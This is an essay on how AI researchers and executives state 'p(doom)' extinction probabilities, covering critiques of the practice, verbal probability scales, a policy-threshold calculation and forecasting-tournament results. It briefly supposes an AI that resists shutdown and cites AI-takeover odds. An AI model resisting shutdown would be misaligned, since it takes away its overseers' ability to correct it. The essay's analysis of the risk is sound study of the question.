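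Another reader, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport, took the post as something close to a threat. His title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, attributes the threat to the whole company, although Hubinger had written "I personally". Hubinger wasn't demanding anything, so "threatened" is a stretch. But Newport's reaction does reflect a difference between Hubinger's estimate and, say, an astronomer's warning about an asteroid, because Hubinger works for a company that is building the thing he is warning about. When such a person gives a 10% chance that it will kill everyone, many listeners will want to know why the work continues before they ask where the number came from.

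Coxon's answer in the thread is that Anthropic's staff believe no one else will act responsibly and so feel they must get there first. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, gave a similar account in a thread he posted in a personal capacity, citing commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

### Does a public figure imply a method?

The longest-running argument was about whether Hubinger should have used a number at all. Gold, who wants AI researchers to stop giving such figures, argues that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, and that Hubinger had neither in the sense most people would assume. Hubinger graduated from college in 2019, and Gold describes people like him as young programmers who know a lot about alignment but lack broad experience of biology, infrastructure, government or how complex systems fail. Gold accepts that technical people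 can usefully put probabilities on uncertain beliefs to compare and update them, but objects to doing so in public, where a warning in words would be enough.

Part of this argument undermines the alternative that Gold recommends. If Hubinger knows too little about how societies fail, and so can't say "more than 10%", he can't say "a serious risk" either. Gold's own statement that "of course" AI poses serious risks is also a probability judgment, with no more data behind it than Hubinger's. Gold's complaint is strongest when it is about the appearance of precision that the number adds.

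Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In Shendruk's view, only an expert's reputation supports the number, so the public has to trust the expert rather than a method. Shendruk adds that averaging many experts' figures wouldn't help, since it would only combine baseless numbers into one. This slightly understates what averaging does, because it cancels out errors that point in different directions. But it leaves any error that the experts share, and nobody can check for a shared error here.

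The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, made a fuller case in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that an insurer can justify a figure to a skeptic by pointing to past car crashes, and an astronomer by pointing to well-tested physics, but a forecaster of AI extinction has only personal judgment, with no track record to support it. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these figures, because people burdened by a policy are entitled to reasons they can examine for themselves.

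This is a strong argument against using "10%" as an input to policy, for example by multiplying it by the number of lives at stake. It is less convincing as an argument that the speaker has no special knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor write that forecasters' hunches about extinction are no "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's". But researchers at AI companies work with models that the public hasn't seen, which is why Axios considers it reckless to ignore them. Lambert grants that many of them have been right "again and again" about what AI would be able to do.

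He doesn't think this record extends to predictions about extinction, and he suspects that working at such a company distorts people's judgment. He describes a "religious energy" at the leading labs, especially Anthropic. So a listener has some reason to give Hubinger's view more weight than a stranger's on future capabilities, but much less reason to do so on whether a capable AI would go on to kill everyone.

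Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended stating such figures in a 2024 post called *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. A non-frequentist probability is a credence that isn't based on a record of past frequencies. Alexander argues that a probability is a convenient way to say how likely someone thinks an event is, not to show how much evidence they have. For someone calling a coin toss, 50% is the right probability of heads both for a coin that a mint has tested thousands of times and for one that has been weighted in an unknown direction, even though the second figure rests on almost no information.

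On this view, people who refuse to give figures still have to say how likely they think something is, and they end up using words such as "unlikely", which are vaguer and no better supported. The experiments on probability phrases confirm the point about vagueness.

Alexander shows that Hubinger could honestly hold and state a credence of more than 10%. Gold and Shendruk mostly don't deny that he held it, but they say the public will take the figure to mean something else. A speaker can mislead people with a sincere statement if he has good reason to expect them to misunderstand it.

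### What outsiders hear

In November 2026 Dean Valentine took up this point on LessWrong, where many readers share Alexander's view of probability. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) describes an exchange that recurs online. An employee of an AI company gives a 20% chance of AI killing everyone. A critic accuses the employee of pretending to have a hard scientific model. A defender replies that a probability is only a report of what the speaker believes.

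Valentine partly agrees with the critic. Among insiders, a 20% chance that AI kills everyone means roughly "it seems unlikely but far from impossible". The probabilities most other people see usually come from an established procedure, as with rain forecasts, odds of surviving an operation and opinion polls. When an apparent expert gives a probability in their own field, these listeners assume that a similar procedure produced it and give the number more weight.

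The insiders' phrase, as Valentine gives it, also directs attention both toward the danger and away from it, while "a 20% chance that AI kills everyone" probably directs it only toward the danger. Even a listener who knew that nobody had calculated the number would therefore hear a different emphasis.

Axios reported something similar in September, writing that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" about a technology without precedent, while people outside hear a safety alarm. But whereas Valentine's insiders use the figure as a rough estimate of how likely the event is, the insiders Axios describes may use it mainly to mean that nobody knows, much as some survey respondents write "50" when they mean "fifty-fifty".

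To show that it is reasonable to assume a figure comes from a method, Valentine imagines a financial adviser who tells a client that their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, then later admits that the number was a guess. The client would be angry even if the adviser had honestly believed the figure, because the setting suggested that it was based on more than a guess.

The comparison is persuasive about advisers, but it exaggerates the case against Hubinger. Clients pay advisers to do calculations, and a figure of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, sounds calculated in a way that "more than 10%" doesn't. Hubinger also began with "I personally think", so anyone who read his post had fair warning that it was an opinion. But far more people will have read about the post than read it carefully, and the wording "admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent" gives no sign that he was offering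 an opinion.

Valentine offers no data on what the public assumes, and Wallsten and Budescu knew of no experiment on a similar question. A researcher could test Valentine's account fairly easily by showing people Hubinger's sentence, asking how they think he arrived at the figure, and seeing whether their own estimates change when they learn that he didn't calculate it. Until someone does, the best evidence is that writers as different as Gold, Shendruk and Valentine all think "10%" sounds more scientific than it is. Tom's Hardware joked that the chance of extinction was slightly lower than the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs, which compares Hubinger's guess with odds for a sport that has a long record of results.

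### Four other ways to say it

Valentine doesn't claim to have a good solution, but suggests four things a researcher could do instead of giving a bare figure.

The first is to explain everything. The researcher says that no good models exist, that experts disagree about basic assumptions, and that they would say 20% if forced to give a number. This keeps the estimate and is honest about its origin. Valentine objects that people usually drop the explanation when they quote the number, and September's coverage supports this. Headline writers left out Hubinger's disclaimer even though it was two words long and in the same sentence as the figure, and a longer explanation would be easier to cut. A researcher might do better to express the doubt in the number itself, for example with "my guess is somewhere between 5 and 40%", because a journalist who shortens that still has to print a wide range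 or invent a figure.

The second is to use words, as in "There is a small but serious chance that AI kills everyone." No one will mistake this for a calculated figure, but it leaves out the estimate. Valentine thinks that is acceptable if the speaker doesn't need to be precise. But the wording could be very imprecise. Kent's colleagues had meant anything from 20% to 80% by "serious possibility". Adding "small" would rule out the top of that range, but readers still wouldn't know whether the speaker meant 1% or 20%. Headline writers could also drop "small" as easily as they dropped "personally".

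A researcher could instead quote the median answer from a survey of machine learning researchers, with its margin of error. As Valentine notes, this is factually correct but isn't the speaker's own answer. If Hubinger had done this, he would have hidden the news that someone in his position was more worried than the typical respondent. It could also worsen the problem of apparent precision, because a reader who sees "5%, plus or minus 1" may well think that someone has measured the risk of extinction to within a percentage point.

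The last option is to decline to give a number and say why. In Valentine's version, the speaker mentions Knightian uncertainty, an economics term for uncertainty too deep to put a probability on, and then says that the risk is "definitely way, way too high" and should be the most important policy priority. Valentine thinks such a speaker has "hardly conveyed anything at all".

That seems too harsh, because a listener learns what the speaker wants done, which for many purposes matters most. It would also satisfy Gold, who asked for warnings without numbers. But the listener can't tell whether the speaker shares their standards. One person might call a 0.1% chance of extinction "way too high", while another might say so only at 20%. A voter who would accept sacrifices to avoid the second risk but not the first would need to know which person was speaking.

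## From "not zero" to "25 percent": figures that say a risk is large enough to act on

For years, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has answered questions about the chance of an AI catastrophe without giving a figure of his own. In May 2024, at an event with MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, he admitted that his p(doom) "is not zero", as MIT Sloan reported. He disliked scoring doomsday from 1 to 100 and preferred to ask what needs to happen to handle AI safety well enough. He was also glad that doomsayers exist, because they make the industry think harder about what it is doing.

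"Not zero" rules out almost nothing, but it let Altman accept that the worry was legitimate and go on to talk about safety work without claiming to know the odds.

On 30 July 2026, a TMZ reporter asked Altman on Capitol Hill for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he called the odds "very low" but refused to give a number or a range. He said anyone who could give an exact number must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future.

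Six weeks later, with Hubinger's "more than 10%" in the news, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief that no gamble with humanity was acceptable (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, a longer account by Shontell (2026), reports that he also called a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade unacceptable. He insisted that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not.

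The 10% in that answer came from Hubinger and the deadline from Coxon. Shontell paraphrases the exchange, so either Shontell or Altman may have combined them. Altman can call the odds "very low" and a 10% risk unacceptable without contradicting himself if "very low" means less than 10%. But to know that OpenAI has stayed below 10%, he needs at least an upper limit on the risk, and in July he had declined to give even a range.

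Altman's wording doesn't set a clear limit either. British participants in one of Juanchich and colleagues' experiments took "the likelihood is low" to mean 18% on average. If "very" halves that, as it did in Mosteller and Youtz's review, "very low" would mean 9%, just under the risk he calls unacceptable. This is a rough guide at best, because the participants were reading climate forecasts.

### Hinton's gut feeling and Amodei's bad outcome

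Geoffrey Hinton gives a figure of 10 to 20% but warns people not to make much of it. On CNN in August 2026, he called such estimates wild guesses and said that people who give them are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Scribner reports. In a BBC interview that Harford cites, Hinton called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

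"Not unreasonable" means that a sensible person could believe in a 10% risk, and it doesn't exclude 3% or 40%. Since leaving Google in 2023, Hinton has been warning that AI is increasingly dangerous, and he seems to use the figure to support that warning. He would presumably give the same warning if his gut feeling were 5% or 30%.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field and the founder of AMI Labs, agrees with Hinton that any estimate of the risk is a wild guess. But he thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Scribner. By comparing AI to a danger people already live with, he suggests, unlike Hinton, that it needs no special alarm.

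The figure people quote for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, refers to a different event. He told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Scribner gives his estimate as a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Neither description mentions extinction. If, say, Amodei thought 40% of those bad outcomes would kill everyone, his estimate of the chance of extinction would be 0.4 × 25% = 10%.

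Axios placed Amodei's 25% just after Hinton's 10 to 20% chance of human extinction, so readers could easily assume that both figures refer to the same outcome. Shontell's September article called Amodei's p(doom) "slightly higher" than Elon Musk's, which is a fair comparison only if the two men meant the same thing by doom. Neither article reports what Amodei concluded from his figure. Anthropic went on building more powerful AI, so he evidently didn't think a 25% chance of disaster was a reason for his own company to stop.

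Reports of Musk's figure also varied a little. Within four days in September, Axios reported that he put the risk "as high as 20%", Scribner at around 20%, and Shontell between 10 and 20%. These could all describe the same remarks, but 20% is the upper limit in Axios and Shontell, while Scribner's wording allows for a figure a little above or below it.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. At the Hinton Lectures that November, he argued against haste by saying that the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if AI were developed as quickly and easily as possible. Wilkins (2026) opened *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* by telling readers that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" over the next year or so. Christiano had given those odds for the most reckless approach, and he had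 not specified a time frame.

Wilkins also quotes Christiano as saying there is "a very real possibility — maybe 20 percent" of people being dead or enslaved within a year. The essay by wennerberg attributes almost the same words to Buck Shlegeris. At least one of them probably names the wrong speaker, which matters to anyone who judges the figure by the speaker's standing.

### When 1% and 10% lead to the same choice

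When the results of her 2023 survey came out, Katja Grace said that a "non-minuscule risk" mattered more than the exact percentage. According to Breezy Scroll, she also thought it significant that most of the researchers did not consider it far-fetched that AI could destroy humanity. She was using the survey to show that the danger deserves attention, and a median of 3% or 8% would have shown that about as well.

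The philosopher Émile Torres replied in the same article that there was no need to panic yet, because surveys of AI experts have a poor track record. Torres cited a 2012 study in which experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's. Torres also thought progress might stall in another "winter", as it had in the 1970s and 80s.

The track record is a good reason to distrust the survey's dates, but the errors since then have mostly not been reassuring. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to need more than a decade to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Within three years, Shontell wrote that OpenAI's newest models were solving problems that had stumped mathematicians for most of a century. Experts may have overestimated how dangerous AI is, but the fact that they underestimated how fast it would improve is no reason to think so.

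A short calculation shows when Grace is right about the exact percentage. Suppose that a government is considering some measure against AI catastrophe. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe if the government does nothing, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the risk that the measure would remove, and C the cost of the measure. The measure lowers the expected loss by p × L × r, so it is worth its cost if

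p × L × r > C, or equivalently p > C / (L × r).

The right-hand side of the second version is the threshold. Anyone whose p exceeds it should support the measure, no matter by how much.

These inputs are only illustrative. Valuing each of about 8 billion lives at $1 million gives L = $8 quadrillion. If a measure removes one hundredth of the risk, r = 1% and L × r = $80 trillion. The threshold for a measure that costs $100 billion, such as a very large research program, is then 0.1 / 80, or 0.125%. For one that costs $10 trillion, close to a tenth of the world's annual economic output, it is 10 / 80, or 12.5%.

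| Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit | Worth $100 billion? | Worth $10 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $80 billion | No | No |
| 1% | $800 billion | Yes | No |
| 10% | $8 trillion | Yes | No |
| 20% | $16 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | $20 trillion | Yes | Yes |

A person who puts p(doom) at 1% and a person who puts it at 25% can still support the same research program. The 10% row matches Gowers's example, in which mathematicians lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, because 1% of a 10% risk is 0.1 points. At $1 million per life, the expected lives saved in his example are worth a little over $8 trillion.

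The $10 trillion measure, however, has a threshold of 12.5%, which falls inside both Hinton's range of 10 to 20% and the 10 to 25% that Scribner reports for Amodei. Even someone who completely trusted either estimate couldn't tell from it whether the measure was worth its cost. A statement like "more than 10%" wouldn't be enough to decide either.

### What the threshold depends on

The percentage gets most of the public attention, but the other inputs are at least as uncertain and matter just as much. If the $10 trillion measure removed half of the risk instead of a hundredth, its threshold would fall from 12.5% to 0.25%, and people who put the risk at 1% and at 25% would agree that the measure was worth taking. If the $100 billion program removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, its threshold would rise to 12.5%. So two people who both say "10 percent" may disagree about a treaty to halt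 AI development because one of them thinks other countries would cheat.

The loss and the probability have to refer to the same event. Suppose the outcomes Amodei calls "really, really" bad would on average do a tenth as much harm as extinction. L × r would then be $8 trillion, and the $10 trillion measure wouldn't be worth its cost even if such an outcome were certain. Anyone who multiplied Amodei's 25% by the value of every human life would greatly overestimate the expected loss.

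Altman's remark that no gamble with humanity is acceptable implies a threshold of zero. The formula gives that result only if acting costs nothing or the loss is infinite. Some people count the loss of all future generations, which could make L thousands of times larger and push the threshold close to zero. A risk described only as "not zero" would then be nearly enough to justify almost any expense. But the same reasoning would apply to every other conceivable threat to humanity's survival, and a government that couldn't afford to prevent them all would still need estimates to decide which to address first.

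The cost of a delay includes the value of whatever good AI would have done in the meantime. Altman believes that AI will eventually lead to cures for all diseases, so from his point of view a delay means more deaths. If a one-year delay led to five million deaths that AI would have prevented, the cost would be $5 trillion at $1 million per death. With r still at 1%, the threshold would be 6.25%. Someone who expects little from AI would put the cost far lower and could reasonably support the delay at a much smaller risk.

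The formula also requires the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the measure, but many stated figures already allow for people doing something. For example, PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* includes the campaign group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, with a note that the "remaining 60%" consists largely of "we can pause", which implies a p(doom) of 40%. Suppose he gives a pause a 50% chance and thinks it would certainly work. His whole 40% then comes from the cases without a pause, so the chance of doom without a pause would be 40 / 50, or 80%. He should use the 80% to judge whether a pause is worthwhile.

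A low figure can be misleading. Someone might say "2 percent" because they are sure that governments will step in before it is too late, and a politician who heard that figure could conclude that there was no need to step in.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using catastrophe percentages in policy also applies to thresholds, though less strongly. "More than 0.125%" is a claim about an event with no track record, and a skeptic can reject it. LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which could put his estimate above or below that threshold, depending on how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is. The threshold argument only requires a speaker's estimate to be accurate to within a factor of ten or more, rather than perhaps a few percentage points. A gut feeling could plausibly be that accurate, but nobody has shown that anyone's is.

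### Why people warn with a figure that means "very unlikely"

The figures people use to warn about AI correspond to reassuring phrases on the official scales. The table gives the phrases for both ends of Hinton's range and for Amodei's 25%, using the vocabularies from earlier sections.

| Scale | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Kent's chart | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Probably not |
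| US intelligence | Very unlikely | Very unlikely or unlikely | Unlikely |
| UK intelligence | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| Climate panel | Unlikely or very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| US weather forecasts, 1980s | Slight chance | Slight chance | – |

An American intelligence analyst who shared Hinton's view would have to write that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Few readers would take that as a call to act, and many would think the analyst was contradicting Hinton.

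Direction explains much of the difference. The phrases from Kent, the intelligence agencies and the climate panel all point toward the event not happening, whereas "a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction" probably points toward extinction. The weather forecasters' "slight chance" is the only phrase in the table that keeps the listener thinking about the event, which suits a forecast because people may want to prepare for rain.

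The official phrases also describe only how likely an event is, but people decide what to do partly by how bad it would be. In one round of Russian roulette, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the chance that the gun fires is 1/6, or 16.7%, which is within Hinton's range. A British analyst would have to call this "highly unlikely", which is correct but not a sound basis for deciding whether to play.

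PauseAI uses this comparison in a list that ranks people's p(doom) values from highest to lowest among other dangers, including a gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumps. Amodei comes just above one pull of the trigger and Musk a little below it, which is where the midpoints of their ranges, 17.5% and 15%, would put them.

The ranking makes the figures easy to picture, but it mixes gut feelings with a chance that can be calculated from the number of chambers in a revolver. PauseAI warns that the values are hard to compare because definitions differ and some estimates lack a time frame. It ends the page by inviting readers to join "however high your p(doom) is", because they probably agree that companies shouldn't gamble with everyone's future. This appeal only requires readers to think the risk is large enough to act on, so the order of the names hardly matters.

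Axios similarly observes, without a ranking, that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a drug or a nuclear reactor. A regulator told that a new drug was "very unlikely" to kill the patient would reject it for most illnesses after learning that this meant one patient in ten. Speakers who warn with a figure rely on listeners to make this kind of comparison themselves.

### A password for insiders

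If the exact figure often doesn't matter, people may be exchanging figures for another reason. Isaac King argued in his 2024 forum post that p(doom) had become a shibboleth, a password that shows who belongs to the group worried about AI. Members celebrate when somebody powerful uses the term, and outsiders find it easy to mock. King mentioned a joke going around that anyone whose p(doom) was too low would lose access to the group's "cuddle pile".

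King also thought the numbers were unpersuasive. He argued that most people find both explicit probabilities and human extinction by AI strange, so hearing them together makes it easy to dismiss the speaker. Campaigners had convinced the world of the dangers of nuclear war and climate change largely without asking the public to accept personal probabilities. He recommended plain language, such as telling people that "we're gambling with our lives" on an unproven technology.

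Two years later Coxon used almost exactly those words, gave no percentage, and reached more than 100 million views, which looks like good evidence for King's advice. But Axios thought the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger had backed it up, and headline writers mostly chose Hubinger's number. Hubinger's job at Anthropic must account for some of that effect, so we can't tell from this episode how much the number added.

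A reader of King's post replied that believing AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone is a much stronger sign of group membership than using any term for that chance. If so, the group would be just as easy to recognize and mock even if everyone stopped giving percentages.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the best-known people warning of extinction, also dislikes the practice, though some of his readers assumed he started it. In 2008 he advised against turning reasoning without numbers into what looks like a numerical probability, because "numbers should come from numbers". He suggests instead asking people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

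Yudkowsky's question is close to Altman's "better question" about what needs to happen for AI to be safe enough, although the two men disagree about nearly everything else on the subject. Both want to talk about the measure, which in the threshold formula means r and C, and a listener can't learn either from a p(doom). But answering Yudkowsky's question still involves probabilities. No policy could bring the risk to exactly zero, so the person answering has to decide whether "prevent" means reducing it to 10%, 1% or less. They also have to say whose policy it is, since a law in one country would have very different effects from a treaty among all countries.

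Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to start the serious conversations we need about AI, such as how to regulate it. He gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast would have missed that customers would want that power in laptops and game consoles, which was what mattered to the company. Similarly, a government could learn the true p(doom) and still not know whether to prepare for engineered viruses or for an AI that resists shutdown.

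### Doom Debates and the gap between 0.1% and 10%

Liron Shapira, who hosts the online show Doom Debates, asks his guests for their p(doom). He concedes to critics that if everyone's answer were between 10 and 90%, arguing over whether 30% or 70% was better would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some object to putting a probability on the question at all, and others give figures such as 0.1%.

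Shapira estimates that the answer gives him only about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. That is about right, since learning whether a guest falls inside or outside the range gives 0.92 bits on average if two thirds of guests are inside it and a third are outside. He thinks this bit is useful because he then knows where to begin the conversation.

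The gap he cares about, between 0.1% and 10%, is larger than it looks. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so moving from the first to the second takes evidence that favors catastrophe by a factor of 999 / 9, or 111. Moving from 10% to 90% takes a factor of only 81. In terms of evidence, someone at 10% is therefore closer to someone at 90% than to someone at 0.1%.

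The threshold calculation also supports Shapira. With the illustrative inputs, a person at 0.1% should oppose even the $100 billion program, since the expected benefit is only $80 billion, while a person at 10% should think it worth 80 times its cost. Describing both as "taking the risk seriously" would hide a disagreement that affects what governments should do.

Shapira's best example is a debate between Max Tegmark, who put his p(doom) above 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who put his below 0.1%. Shapira found the debate much clearer once they had given these figures, and thinks they disagree on policy because their figures differ.

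People's views on regulation could also influence the figures they give. Someone who dislikes regulation has a motive to give a low figure, and someone who has spent years campaigning for it has a motive to give a high one. If the figures were badges of group membership, they would match people's policies just as closely as they did for Tegmark and Ball. Their debate shows that an answer can sort people into camps, but it doesn't show whether the answer is an estimate or a badge.

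Among the heads of AI companies, figures and behavior match less closely. Altman calls the odds "very low" and told Shontell that he would have no trouble standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development. Musk and Amodei have given much higher figures but kept building. Wilkins asks why researchers who believe their products could wipe out humanity aren't spending every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls".

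Chief executives who give such figures but keep their companies open may not really believe the figures, or they may think stopping would achieve very little because competitors would carry on. Shontell puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. With p = 10% and L = $8 quadrillion, closing the company would be worth losing that whole sum if it removed more than 0.73 / 800 of the risk, or about 0.09%. A chief executive who sincerely gives 10%, accepts these values and keeps such a company open must therefore believe that closing it would remove less than a thousandth of the risk, or would increase it by leaving the field to someone more reckless.

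## Testing whether catastrophe percentages behave like quantities

A length stays the same whether someone gives it in inches or in centimeters. If a catastrophe percentage is a quantity like this, someone who puts the risk at 2% should answer "1 in 50" when asked for a "1 in N" figure. The figure should also fit the person's other answers and change when they learn something relevant. The most trustworthy figures should come from people whose checkable forecasts have turned out well.

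Someone who uses a figure to show that they take the risk seriously doesn't have to meet any of these conditions. They only need a number that conveys roughly how worried they are.

Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, and it put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Readers discussing the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* picked out this result from the 754-page report.

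In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw the probabilities of ten events, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning at some point in life, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
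| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With the illustrative inputs used earlier, the threshold for a $100 billion safety program was a risk of 0.125%. The median graduate would have supported the program according to the first survey and firmly opposed it according to the second.

The institute changed both the form of the answer and the examples beside it, so we can't tell which mattered more. Both medians are slightly lower than the chance of a newborn becoming president. Many people may have reasoned only that extinction must be less likely than the rare events on the list. One reader proposed separating the two effects by giving some people the rare examples as percentages, and others the "1 in X" form with more common examples, such as a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. Another reader thought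 the form itself mattered, because "0.1%" sounds low and "1 in a thousand" sounds high. On that view, some people mean "possible, but extremely unlikely" and pick whatever number seems to fit that description in the form they are given.

AI Impacts argued that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. These graduates wrote 2% for a risk they later put at 1 in 30 million, which weakens that argument, at least for the general public.

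Nobody gave the "1 in X" version to the tournament's experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to affect them less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be large. If the new format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, a 3% risk would become 1 in 33,000. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* included finding and validating better ways to ask for low probabilities among the institute's plans for later research.

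The public's answers are unstable even when the question stays the same. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two identically worded surveys by Greenberg, each with more than 200 people, whose medians were 1% and 0.00001%. Greenberg offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. In a 2015 study by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest option was 1%, labeled "No chance, almost no chance", and 20% was labeled "Slight possibility". A respondent could choose a phrase without considering the number, and the researchers would still have recorded a percentage. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

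This evidence strongly favors reading the general public's figures as verbal phrases rather than quantities. A vague belief can still include a rough quantity, but a belief that covers both 2% and 1 in 30 million is too vague to be useful as one. The question is still open for experts, and settling it would take little effort.

### Eleven factors of ten

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The participants forecast alone and in teams, explained their reasons in writing and tried to persuade one another. The table gives each group's median chance of extinction caused by AI, with the college graduates included for comparison.

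| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| College graduates | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The experts' median is about 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. But the differences within each group are far larger. Half of the superforecasters' answers for 2100 form a clump next to zero on an ordinary chart, but they are spread out on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. The highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, a distance of eleven steps. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty for 2100, but their answers for 2030 covered about ten steps.

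*Variation in the extinction risk predictions* reports that seven participants, six of them superforecasters, put the probability of AI extinction at exactly zero. Taken literally, zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind, which is an odd position for a superforecaster. They probably meant "too small to bother with", and the same may be true of many of the tiny figures. A forecaster would need a record of millions of forecasts to show that "1 in a million" was better calibrated than "1 in a trillion", so the difference between them probably conveys little more than how firmly the person wanted to say no.

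The tournament participants can't have been measuring something if they disagreed this much, but they may still have been reporting honest credences, which can differ widely without anyone making a mistake. They also don't seem to have followed a shared convention, because they used the whole range, whereas the answers in the surveys of AI researchers clustered on a few round figures.

Both groups' median estimates also rose with the length of the period. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups thought a catastrophe much more likely than extinction, with experts giving 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and superforecasters 9% and 1%. This consistency is only modest evidence that the percentages behave like quantities, because it is easy to be consistent when the questions appear side by side.

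People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. The risks themselves may be linked, since AI could help someone make a pathogen. But a person's general outlook, or how readily they give small numbers, would produce the same correlation.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and AI risk is a major concern in that movement. Another reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

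### Far apart for 2100, closer over 1,000 years

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were concerned experts. The two groups disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

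After eight weeks, the skeptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, about 167 times as high. The institute also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. On that question, the median was 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group.

The skeptics, at 0.12%, and the concerned group, at 20%, both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Someone who heard only the two catastrophe percentages would miss this agreement and assume that the skeptics considered AI safe. The groups disagreed more about what would follow and how fast. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

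These answers are some of the best evidence that a catastrophe percentage can be an estimate. If the skeptics had been giving low figures just to signal their skepticism, they would probably not have given 30% to any version of an AI disaster. They seem to have distinguished between the questions. But the institute changed both the period and the outcome, so the answers don't show how much each contributed. People who gave figures of 30 and 40% for the next millennium could also have meant "who knows?", much like those who answer "fifty-fifty" in other surveys. Many people in both groups stressed that they weren't claiming to predict the distant future with confidence.

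### Whether the figures move with evidence

Few people changed their minds in either project. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. In the smaller project, the skeptics' forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants said the arguments weren't the reason for the change.

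We would expect this stubbornness if the figures showed which camp people belonged to, but it also fits careful estimation. Both groups could summarize the other side's case well, and a person who has already allowed for an argument shouldn't change their figure on hearing it again.

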